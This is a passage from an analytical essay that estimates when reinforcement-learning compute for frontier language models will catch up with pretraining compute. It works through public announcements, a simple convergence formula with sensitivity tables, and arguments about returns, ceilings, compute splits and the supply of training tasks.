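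In September 2025, Epoch AI counted o3 among the models trained with less than about 6e25 FLOP in total, so its RL compute must have been lower than that. If o3 used at least as much RL compute as R1, the amount was between about 1e22 and a few times 1e25 FLOP. That range covers more than three orders of magnitude, and the evidence doesn't favour any particular point in it.

### The chart from the launch of o3

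The growth of RL compute is easier to estimate than the total amount, because a company can reveal a ratio without revealing either number. When OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, its livestream included a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. The last point for o3 is at ten times the compute of the last point for o1. The presenters didn't explain what the horizontal axis measured.

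Josh You concluded that the chart's axis almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest o1 point has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25 percent on AIME. If the axis showed total training compute, the upper limit on o3's total would mean that this early version used less than 6e21 FLOP, a fiftieth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Much larger models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model that small could hardly have solved a quarter of the problems.

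OpenAI would also have had to train a series of models without most of their pretraining, for no obvious purpose. If the axis shows RL compute, the points are versions of a fully pretrained model at different stages of RL, and the early scores make sense.

It is less clear what the tenfold increase consisted of. OpenAI may have given o3 ten times as many problems, let it write longer attempts, used a larger model, or combined these. The company also hasn't said whether its compute figure includes both writing the attempts and updating the weights. If it counted the same way for both models, the tenfold ratio is more reliable than any estimate of the absolute amount of compute.

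In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and one more for o3, and refers to "the 10,000x RL-scaling we saw for o3's training". Most of that range is compute added during o1's own training. Only the final factor of ten compares one finished model with the next, so only that factor, not the whole range, indicates how fast OpenAI was increasing its RL runs.

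### From one step to a growth rate

The essay's growth rate, tenfold every three to five months, is based on the four-month gap between the releases of o1 and o3, plus or minus one month. We can't tell from a single step how much the pace varies from one model to the next, so the range shouldn't be read as a margin of error.

Release dates are also only a rough substitute for training dates. A developer tests a finished model before releasing it, and may hold it back for commercial reasons. If OpenAI waited equally long to release both models, the delays cancel out. But if it finished training o1 three months before release and o3 only one month before, the two runs ended six months apart. The same tenfold increase would then mean 100-fold growth a year, rather than the 1,000-fold implied by a four-month gap.

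The four-month gap may be misleading. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, seven months before o3, and measuring from that release gives growth of about 50-fold a year. But OpenAI had announced o3 by January 2025, well before releasing it, so some version of the model existed by then. If the version on the chart was largely finished by then, the gap between the training runs may have been shorter than four months. A two-month gap would imply million-fold growth a year, which no company could sustain for long.

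All of these rates are far above the fourfold to fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs, so the argument that RL would catch up holds for any of them, but the date depends on which rate is right.

### Other large increases

Two other companies have disclosed RL increases of a similar size. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, according to The Information. Grok 3 had been released in February, just under five months earlier.

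In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, released the programming model Composer 1.5. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled RL "20x further" than for Composer 1, which came out "a few months" before. If "a few months" means three or four, RL scaled tenfold every 2.3 to 3.1 months. Cursor doesn't explicitly say that the 20x refers to compute, though the next sentence of the announcement is about compute. Both models started from the same pretrained model, so the increase didn't come from making the model larger.

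Ord suggests that RL compute grew another tenfold from o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He infers this from how many tokens the models need to reach a given score. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed only about a third as many tokens. On two benchmarks, GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3. But better training data or methods could have produced the same saving with much less compute, so this is weaker evidence than a company's own statement.

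| Models | Increase in RL | Time between releases | Time per tenfold increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 10 times | 4 months | 4 months | OpenAI's chart, with RL compute inferred as its axis |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 10 times | just under 5 months | just under 5 months | xAI's statement |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 10 times | just under 4 months | just under 4 months | Ord's inference from token use |
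| Composer 1 to 1.5 | 20 times | "a few months" | 2.3 to 3.1 months, if "a few" is three or four | Cursor's statement |

The rates are close to the range in the essay, which makes the o1-to-o3 step look less like a fluke. They are probably still higher than the usual pace, because a table of announcements misses the smaller steps. Companies like to announce tenfold or twentyfold increases, and have little reason to mention a model whose RL compute only doubled.

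The forecast also concerns the largest RL runs at any company, and a company that starts late can grow faster than the leaders while it catches up. If Grok 3 used much less RL compute than o1, part of xAI's tenfold increase only brought it level with OpenAI. Cursor's growth calls for even more caution, because the company was training a specialised programming model and may have started from a very small RL run. Both companies' announcements also compared RL with pretraining, which helps show how close the two are to parity but not how fast RL compute is growing.

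### Epoch AI's estimate of September 2025

In its September 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI wrote in a note that, by "one estimate", post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. The note gives no data or calculation, and the number is exactly what the step from o1 to o3 implies, so it may not be a second measurement or more precise than the range in May. The estimate could have taken Grok 4 into account, since xAI had announced its tenfold increase two months earlier, but nothing in the article indicates that it did.

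The note also refers to all post-training, while the May forecast was about RL. It adds that growth would have been even faster if developers could build RL environments more quickly. The four-month figure is best treated as a repeat of the original observation, so it gives forecasters no reason to narrow their range of growth rates. Besides that observation, they have one announced step each from xAI and Cursor. This evidence doesn't include two consecutive steps from any of the three companies, so forecasters can't use it to tell whether any of them kept up the pace.

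## Calculating the date and how far it moves

Calculating when RL compute will reach the frontier takes four numbers: the compute of today's largest RL runs, the compute of today's largest training runs, and the growth rate of each. The arithmetic is short, so anyone can redo it when better estimates appear.

### The formula

Let R be today's RL compute and F today's frontier training compute, and let r and f be their growth rates in orders of magnitude a year. After t years, RL compute has grown to R × 10^(rt) and frontier compute to F × 10^(ft). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

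log10(R) + r × t = log10(F) + f × t

t = log10(F / R) / (r − f)

The numerator is the gap between RL compute and the frontier, in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes. If RL compute grows no faster than the frontier, the gap never closes and the formula has no meaningful answer.

Growth rates usually have to be converted to orders of magnitude per year first. Tenfold growth every m months is 12/m orders of magnitude per year, so tenfold every four months is 3. Growth by a factor of x every year is log10(x), so fourfold a year is about 0.6.

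### The May 2025 forecast in numbers

Josh You illustrated the crossing with a chart in his essay for Epoch AI, and his inputs are enough to reproduce it. He took 6e23 FLOP for the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 and just over 1e26 for the largest training runs. With RL growing tenfold every four months and the frontier fourfold a year, the calculation is:

Gap = log10(1e26 / 6e23) = 2.22 orders of magnitude

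Closing speed = 3 − 0.60 = 2.40 orders of magnitude a year

Time = 2.22 / 2.40 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months

Eleven months from May 2025 is April 2026, in line with his "perhaps within a year". The date moves when one or two of the inputs change:

| Inputs | Time from May 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 months | April 2026 |
| RL grows tenfold every three months | 8 months | January 2026 |
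| RL grows tenfold every five months | 15 months | August 2026 |
| Frontier at 4.6e26 FLOP | 14 months | July 2026 |
| o3 at ten times the essay's figure for R1 | 6 months | November 2025 |
| o3 at ten times the corrected figure for R1 | 15 months | August 2026 |
| o3 at ten times the corrected figure, frontier at 4.6e26 | 18 months | November 2026 |

The second and third rows cover the essay's range of growth rates and give dates from January to August 2026. If the footnote's "by 2026" means by the start of the year, it is right only at the fast end of that range.

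The figure of 4.6e26 is the estimate for xAI's Grok 3 in Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The essay put the frontier only at "more than 1e26", and using that lower limit as the target gives a date that is too early.

The last three rows assume that o1 used as much RL compute as R1, which puts o3 at ten times R1's level. With the essay's figure for R1, o3 used 6e24 FLOP for RL and convergence was six months away. With the corrected figure of about 1e22 FLOP, o3 used about 1e23, and convergence comes in August 2026, or in November if Grok 3 is the target.

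The correction to R1 and the step from o1 to o3 move the date in opposite directions, and together they make it four months later than in the simple calculation. The Decoder's report on the forecast gave 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP as the compute used in RL stages at the time. That range gives dates from March to August 2026, which fits the report's summary that RL could catch up "as soon as next year".

### Starting level and growth rate

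The next table gives the months from May 2025 to frontier convergence for a wider range of starting levels and growth rates. The frontier starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year throughout.

| RL compute in May 2025 | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | 14 | 20 | 27 | 34 | 121 |
| 1e23 FLOP | 11 | 15 | 20 | 26 | 90 |
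| 6e23 FLOP | 8 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 67 |
| 6e24 FLOP | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 37 |
| 3e25 FLOP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as Josh You inferred, an estimate of the starting level that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only five months. A forecast is possible only because this shift is so small, since nobody outside OpenAI knows o3's RL compute to within a factor of ten.

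If RL compute grows more slowly, the date becomes more sensitive to the starting level. At tenfold a year, RL would gain only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year on the frontier, which grows by 0.6. Starting from 6e23 FLOP, RL would need more than five and a half years to catch up, and a tenfold error in the starting level would move the date by two and a half years.

Solving the formula for the growth rate gives the pace needed to converge by a particular date. To converge within a year of May 2025 from 6e23 FLOP, RL compute had to grow tenfold every 4.2 months, almost exactly the pace from o1 to o3. From 1e23 it had to grow tenfold every 3.3 months, and from 1e22 every 2.6 months, faster than anything in the essay's range. Convergence "within a year" therefore required either a fairly high starting level or growth at the top of the range.

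### Which undisclosed figures matter most

The figures that developers don't disclose can be ranked by how far each one moves the date when it varies over a plausible range and everything else stays as in the first calculation.

| Figure | Range | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of RL compute | Tenfold every 2 to 7 months | 19 months |
| o3's RL compute | 1e22 to 3e25 FLOP | 17 months |
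| Size of the base model | 1 to 27 times R1's | Up to 7 months |
| Utilisation during RL | 1 to 20 percent | Up to 6 or 7 months |
| Choice of frontier run | GPT-4.5 to Grok 3 | 4 months |

The growth rate of reinforcement learning compute moves the date most, though only by a small margin. Its range is based on the shortest and longest plausible gaps between o1 and o3. The growth rate also determines how much every other error moves the date, because each error is divided by the speed at which reinforcement learning compute catches up with pretraining compute. The estimate of the growth rate rests on very few observations.

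o3's RL compute is so uncertain partly because the size of the base model and the utilisation are uncertain. The 17 months already includes their effects, so they shouldn't be added to it. Which of the two matters depends on how the forecaster estimated RL compute.

Estimating compute from token counts requires knowing how many active weights processed each token. If o1 had four times as many active weights as R1 and wrote the same number of tokens, its RL compute was four times R1's and the date comes three months earlier. The upper end of 27 times is the ratio of o1's price to R1's, which is surely too high an estimate of their relative size.

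Someone who starts from GPU-hours or dollars needs the utilisation instead. Denain and Wu (2026) had to assume a value in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* when they estimated what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on training. Their main text gives 5 to 20 percent for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for RL. Either RL range is wide enough to move the date by three to five months, and together they span a factor of 20. The discrepancy suggests that people outside the companies know little about RL utilisation.

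The frontier run is the easiest of the five to estimate, but the date still depends on which run is chosen. Epoch AI estimates 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and 4.6e26 for Grok 3. It rates only the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision and calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. RL starting from 6e23 FLOP converges in ten months if the frontier run is GPT-4.5 and in 14 if it is Grok 3. The forecast was about the largest runs at any company, so Grok 3 is the right choice, although GPT-4.5 may be a better guide to what OpenAI could do next.

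The date also depends on how much of the largest run's compute RL can use. If pretraining uses half of it, RL has to reach only half of the frontier figure, and the date comes a month and a half earlier.

The growth rate of frontier training compute has little effect on the convergence date as long as RL compute grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, projects about 3.5-fold a year in future. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and Redwood doesn't expect runs to keep getting longer. The remaining growth comes from spending (about 2.6-fold a year) and computation per dollar (about 1.35-fold), which multiply to about 3.5-fold. Raising frontier growth from 3.5-fold to sixfold delays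 convergence by just over a month. If RL compute grew only tenfold a year, the same change would delay it by about five years.

### Own-model parity comes sooner

For own-model parity, the target is fixed once pretraining ends. If a developer keeps applying more RL to the same pretrained model, as Cursor did for Composer 1.5, f is zero and the formula becomes:

t = log10(pretraining compute / RL compute) / r

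The base model's pretraining compute is fixed and usually smaller than that of the largest runs, and both of these make the date earlier. Redwood Research takes GPT-4o to be the base model for o1 and guesses that o3 used GPT-4.1. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-4.1 but estimates 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which can serve for both. If RL compute starts at 6e23 FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, it reaches 3.8e25 in seven months, compared with 11 months to catch up with the frontier. If it starts at 1e23, it takes ten months, compared with 15.

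Slower growth widens the difference. At tenfold a year, RL that starts from 6e23 FLOP reaches own-model parity in 1.8 years, while frontier convergence takes 5.6 years. Two forecasters who agree on every input could therefore give dates almost four years apart if one means own-model parity and the other means frontier convergence.

A forecaster who counts tokens can leave the size of the base model out of this calculation, although it matters for frontier convergence. Both stages use the same number of active weights, so at 8 FLOP per weight per token for RL and 6 for pretraining, a model reaches parity when it has generated three quarters as many tokens in RL as it was pretrained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 11 trillion tokens. R1-Zero generated roughly 20 to 40 billion, several hundred times fewer. At tenfold growth every four months, closing that gap would take about ten months.

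By contrast, the original estimate for R1 put RL at nearly a fifth of pretraining compute, which meant parity was less than three months away. In his analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil calculated that RL would already have used as many GPU-hours as pretraining if its utilisation had been about 5 percent, a fifth of the rate in pretraining, but he rejected this as unrealistic. Based on DeepSeek's own count of GPU-hours, parity was about six months away.

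Two outside judgements of o3's RL compute disagree. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that o3's RL had taken about as much GPU time as pretraining GPT-4. Since GPT-4 used a little over half as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, own-model parity in GPU time would have been roughly a month away. Epoch AI wrote in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that RL was still a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3. If "small" means 5 percent, parity was about five months away. Neither gives data for its view, but at this growth rate even a tenfold disagreement about o3 moves the date by only four months.

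### Errors to look for

The most serious error is to treat one observed step as a steady rate. The formula assumes that RL compute keeps growing tenfold every four months until it reaches the frontier, which from 6e23 FLOP means nearly three more steps like the one from o1 to o3. If instead the next tenfold increase takes four months, the one after it six, and each later one 50% longer than the one before, RL reaches the frontier after about 26 months, in July 2027, instead of 11. The first step takes four months in both cases, so nobody could have told them apart in May 2025.

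Mixing units is harder to spot because the result looks reasonable. Redwood Research's post explicitly gives its guess about o3 in GPU time. A reader might look up GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP and enter it as o3's RL compute, which would put convergence with a 1e26 FLOP frontier about three and a half months away. If RL used the chips a fifth as efficiently as pretraining, the same GPU time would yield only about 4e24 FLOP, doubling the wait to seven months.

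Some calculations also assume that the frontier doesn't move. Josh You's rule of thumb was that growth could slow "within a year or so" if RL was less than three orders of magnitude behind. If RL compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year, closing a gap of that size takes a year with a fixed frontier and 15 months with one that grows fourfold a year, which still fits "a year or so". But if RL compute grows tenfold a year, ignoring the frontier's growth can shorten a wait of five and a half years to just over two.

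A date can look more precise than its inputs allow, because errors in the inputs are often larger than the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Erdil allowed for a factor of two either way in his figure for R1, which would move the date of convergence by a month and a half. The actual error was about 60-fold, which moves the date by nine months.

RL compute also grows in jumps, while the formula describes smooth growth. Suppose o3 used 6e24 FLOP of RL compute in April 2025 and a new model with ten times as much followed every four months. The August model would fall short of the frontier and the December model would pass it by a factor of almost three, whereas the formula gives November. Forecasts in this field can reasonably be precise to a half-year, so April 2026 in the first calculation is only a midpoint.

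### Later projections

In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that growth rates "likely can't be sustained for much more than a year", because tripling post-training compute would soon be much like tripling the whole compute budget.

That condition is stricter than own-model parity. When RL is half of a run's compute, tripling RL only doubles the total. The total nearly triples (2.8 times) if RL is nine tenths of the run, which means RL uses nine times as much compute as pretraining. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, though, its share rises from half to nine tenths in less than four months, so the difference hardly affects the date.

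The September statement allows more time than the May calculation. If convergence was due in April 2026, less than seven months remained when the article came out. The two are compatible, because "not much more than a year" sets an outer limit and April 2026 falls within it. But a best guess of about a year would imply a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude in September, wider than the 2.2 in May, even though RL was supposed to have been catching up fast during those four months. In that case, either RL had started about ten times lower than the essay assumed, or it had grown more slowly. The revised figures for R1 make the lower start quite plausible.

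Redwood Research started from the supply of chips and estimated that the compute AI companies already had in May 2025 would allow about 30 times as much RL as o3 had used. It expected RL to catch up with the available compute "pretty soon" but gave no date. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, the formula gives six months, or seven if the available compute grows 3.5-fold a year, which points to the end of 2025. This is several months earlier than the date from the first calculation, mainly because Redwood assumed that o3 had already used a lot of RL.

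Ord was less specific still. He wrote that scale-ups of RL on the scale of 10,000-fold "will soon be impractical", without saying how soon.

In Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, a small play-money prediction market, traders bet on whether a model with near-frontier performance would use more FLOP for fine-tuning than for its own pretraining before 2026. Fine-tuning here includes supervised training on synthetic data as well as all RL, so the threshold is easier to meet than parity for RL alone. In January 2026 the market's creator judged the answer unclear and reopened trading until the end of the year. Traders have since put the chance of a yes at 37 percent.

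That price roughly matches the calculations for GPT-4o, which put own-model parity in December 2025 for the higher starting level and March 2026 for the lower one, on either side of the deadline. But the price is weak evidence because few people have traded. The creator will also cancel the market if the answer is still unclear at the end of 2026, so a trader who expects no disclosure has little reason to bet.

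## What could stop RL compute from reaching pretraining

The dates calculated so far assume that developers want to keep multiplying RL compute until it reaches the scale of pretraining. Developers would stop earlier if extra RL improved their models too little to justify the cost, or if they couldn't find enough suitable tasks.

### Ord's comparison of slopes

OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which a finished model uses when it answers. Each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 20 to 80 percent on the inference chart and from about 33 to 66 percent on the RL chart.

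The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute to produce the same gain. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute. At the exact reading of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, climbing from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times more. OpenAI's later chart for o3, which uses a different version of AIME, rises from about 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude. At that rate, the same 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more.

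Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match a jump between early GPT models, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, as the AIME comparison suggests, matching the jump would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This estimate is much less certain than the AIME comparison, because it combines a ratio from other systems with one from a single mathematics test. If RL were as effective as inference per order of magnitude, the estimate would fall to 1,000 times.

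In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that Ord had read his slopes from a few data points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's paper partly addresses the axis problem by reproducing a version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. But the RL curves still come from one company and one competition.

Epoch AI's other objection is that better algorithms can steepen the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as much with each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would reduce the required increase in RL compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that these experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over. It also expects that better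 and more varied tasks have made RL more efficient since o3, but it has no measurement of this.

### Why RL might have a shallower slope

Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he writes that a model gets a token's worth of information from each token in pretraining. In RL, it may get a single right-or-wrong score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

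For its slope to be shallower, however, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on. A constant disadvantage wouldn't change the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute to teach the same thing, its curve would sit four orders of magnitude further to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add just as much.

Longer attempts could have this effect. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord found a gap of the same size, although he compared RL with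 inference, not with RL at a fixed length.

Repeating the same problems could also reduce the slope, because the model learns less from each repeat. A developer can fix this by paying for new problems. While RL runs were small, adding compute was cheaper than adding problems. As spending on compute grows, new problems become the better use of money, and the slope should recover somewhat.

### When low returns still justify the cost

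By Ord's figures, using ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The developer pays for the RL once but for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

Suppose a developer has spent $10 million on RL and expects to spend $300 million running the model for its customers. Increasing RL tenfold would cost another $90 million, but the model could then reach the same scores with about a third of the tokens, saving about $200 million. A further tenfold increase would cost $900 million and save only about $65 million. Total spending is lowest when the developer spends about $60 million on RL and $120 million on running the model.

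This one-to-two ratio doesn't depend on the starting amounts, as long as the exchange rate stays the same. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them. If a developer spends twice as much on running a model as on pretraining it, the cheapest plan is to spend as much on RL as on pretraining, even at Ord's exchange rate. If RL had twice the slope, the cheapest plan would be to spend as much on RL as on running the model.

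The calculation leaves out falling inference prices, which reduce the savings from RL. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. But customers may use a cheaper model more, which could offset some of that reduction.

Epoch AI points out that RL also lets models do things they could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning useful. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was probably its base. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. In such cases, developers use RL to make more inference worthwhile rather than to reduce the amount they need.

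Ord's slopes are a stronger argument against scaling RL compute far beyond pretraining compute than against matching it. In November 2025 he still thought 10 or 100 times more RL might bring a jump or two in reasoning ability, and the total cost of a training run rises steeply only once RL is a large part of it.

### Ceilings

Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to pass rates on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its formula is:

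R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a ninefold increase in compute, from a third of Cmid to three times Cmid, takes the model from 10 percent of its total gain to 90 percent. Another tenfold increase would add very little, because only 10 percent of the gain remains.

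But each curve describes one model on one set of problems, and developers can change both. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, and by using more attempts per step. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook their 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the RL compute. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as how to average the scores, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

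When a model's performance levels off during RL, its developer may respond with a bigger run that uses longer attempts, larger batches or a larger model. Each of these methods uses more compute, so saturation would keep RL compute below pretraining compute only if they stopped working or cost too much.

Khatri and colleagues also used the curves to predict performance later in a run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-weight model accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000, and one fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a Scout run successfully predicted performance up to 45,000. From three repeat runs with ScaleRL, they estimated the uncertainty of the ceiling at about 0.02.

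Converting the 100,000 GPU-hours to FLOP shows how far this evidence is from frontier scale. The experiments ran on Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. The table compares four estimates of the run's compute with the 5e26 FLOP used for Grok 4:

| Assumption | RL compute | How many times smaller than Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|
| Token count, with every attempt at its limit | 1.4e22 FLOP | 36,000 |
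| 5 percent utilisation | 4.5e22 FLOP | 11,000 |
| 20 percent utilisation | 1.8e23 FLOP | 2,800 |
| Peak speed throughout | 9e23 FLOP | 560 |

The token count assumes 7,400 steps, with 2,048 attempts per step and at most 14,336 tokens per attempt. Khatri and colleagues say each step used 2,048 "prompts", but they probably meant attempts, because they also call the batch 2.5 times larger than usual, and their usual batch was 768 attempts. If they meant 2,048 problems with 16 attempts each, the upper limit on compute rises to 2.2e23 FLOP, which is still less than 1/2,000 of the figure for Grok 4.

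The successful prediction for the 8-billion-weight model covered a single doubling of compute. Reaching Grok 4's scale from the first three estimates in the table would take 11 to 15 doublings. The study is good evidence that a developer can predict the second half of a run from the first, but it can't establish the ceiling for a frontier model trained on different tasks.

### The best split between pretraining and RL

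Even if pretraining and RL both keep improving a model, a developer with a fixed budget must do less pretraining to do more RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measures this trade-off using chess models, which are small enough for researchers to repeat both stages many times.

The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned models on examples that listed possible continuations before choosing one. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, and fitted this law to the results:

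Score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10(C) − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the RL compute in FLOP. The function f gives the score after 1e20 FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The function g gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

Under this law, a model with a lower loss after pretraining scores higher after the same amount of RL, and a model pretrained on more tokens gains more from each increase in RL. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL. For the smallest of the four models, the researchers could also estimate the ceiling on RL performance, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher after better pretraining.

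They then used the law to find the split with the highest predicted score. RL's share in that split rose from about 20 percent of total compute for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. In the actual runs of the 20-million-weight model, RL's best share rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. Starting RL early on a small budget left the model too weak to benefit much, but as the budget grew, further pretraining added less and RL became the better use of compute.

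If the best share kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, it would reach 50 percent, or own-model parity, at about 900 billion weights. The line isn't reliable enough at that size to show that parity is best for very large models, because it extends to roughly 1,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Grok 4 also used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest budget the researchers modelled.

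The law is already less accurate for the largest models tested. When the researchers left out all the runs with 680 million weights and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out any other size. The predicted score also changes very little near the best split, so a small error in the law could move that split a long way.

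Chess differs from language in ways that affect the split. The models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, and a program could check every move exactly. Pretraining loss also fell much faster with additional data, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with an estimated value of about 0.28 for language models. The best split depends on how quickly the gains from pretraining shrink, so a different exponent could change it. In a further test, more pretraining again made RL more effective, this time for a model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematical text. This supports the general form of the law but not the specific shares.

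The split also depends on what the developer wants to improve. The law predicts how often a model solves a puzzle on a single attempt. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better choice.

The chess study measured its budget in FLOP, but a developer is more likely to run short of chip time. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute, lower utilisation during RL reduces it by a similar amount whatever the split, so the best share of chip time should stay about the same. If RL took 28 percent of chip time at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, it would use only about 7 percent of the FLOP. The best split in practice could therefore be much further from parity in FLOP than the chess results suggest.

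### Skills that only RL can teach

A law of this kind compares two ways of improving the same skill, but some skills hardly appear in pretraining text. For example, people rarely write down every command, mistake and correction in a week of programming. If RL is the only practical way to teach such work, the developer has to decide how much the new skill is worth, and can't work that out from the best split for chess or mathematics.

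RL could then take most of the budget even if its best share under the law were small. Suppose that share is 10 percent for skills that both stages can improve. A developer might still spend more on RL than on pretraining to teach dozens of kinds of office work, because slightly better pretraining wouldn't enable the model to do any of them. A shortage of new text would also raise RL's share by making further pretraining less useful.

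Epoch AI says that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL beyond mathematics and programming. This makes the argument more plausible and also means returns on AIME are a poor guide to how much developers want to spend. But each new area needs its own tasks and a reliable way to score them.

### The supply of tasks

Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. With 2,048 attempts per step and 16 per problem, their longest run would have gone through the set about 18 times. They removed problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time, so the model trained on the harder ones more often.

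A run on the scale of Grok 4 would need far more problems. A model with 100 billion active weights would have to generate about 600 trillion tokens to use 5e26 FLOP on RL. If each attempt took 20,000 tokens and the developer again used 16 attempts per problem and 18 passes, the run would need about 110 million problems. If each attempt took 200,000 tokens, it would need 11 million.

These numbers also show how much a developer could afford to pay for each task. At $2 per H100-hour and 10 percent utilisation, 5e26 FLOP costs about $2.8 billion, or about $25 for each of the 110 million shorter tasks and $250 for each of the 11 million longer ones. If tasks cost more than this, the developer would spend more on them than on compute. Software that generates many variations of a task could keep the cost per task down, but only if the model still learned something from each variation.

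A shortage of tasks affects the catch-up date more directly than a shallow slope does, because a developer can't use chips for RL without tasks to train the model on. Epoch AI already treated the supply of RL environments as a limit in its September 2025 note on post-training growth.

### Long attempts

Longer tasks reduce the number of problems a developer needs, but each attempt takes more time. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 1 million tokens takes about five and a half hours. If the model had to finish all its attempts before each update, 7,400 updates would take nearly five years.

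Developers can shorten this time by updating the weights while the model is still writing its attempts. Khatri and colleagues let the updates run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts, which worked best of the settings they tried. With the same limit, the 7,400 steps would take about seven months. A developer could also use the same amount of compute in less time by taking fewer steps with more attempts in each. This need not make the final model worse, since larger batches raised the ceiling on performance in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

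Long attempts therefore limit the number of updates more than they limit compute. They also give the model less to learn from per token if it is scored only once, at the end. Scoring intermediate steps would help, but the developer would need a reliable way to judge unfinished work.

### Experiments before the final run

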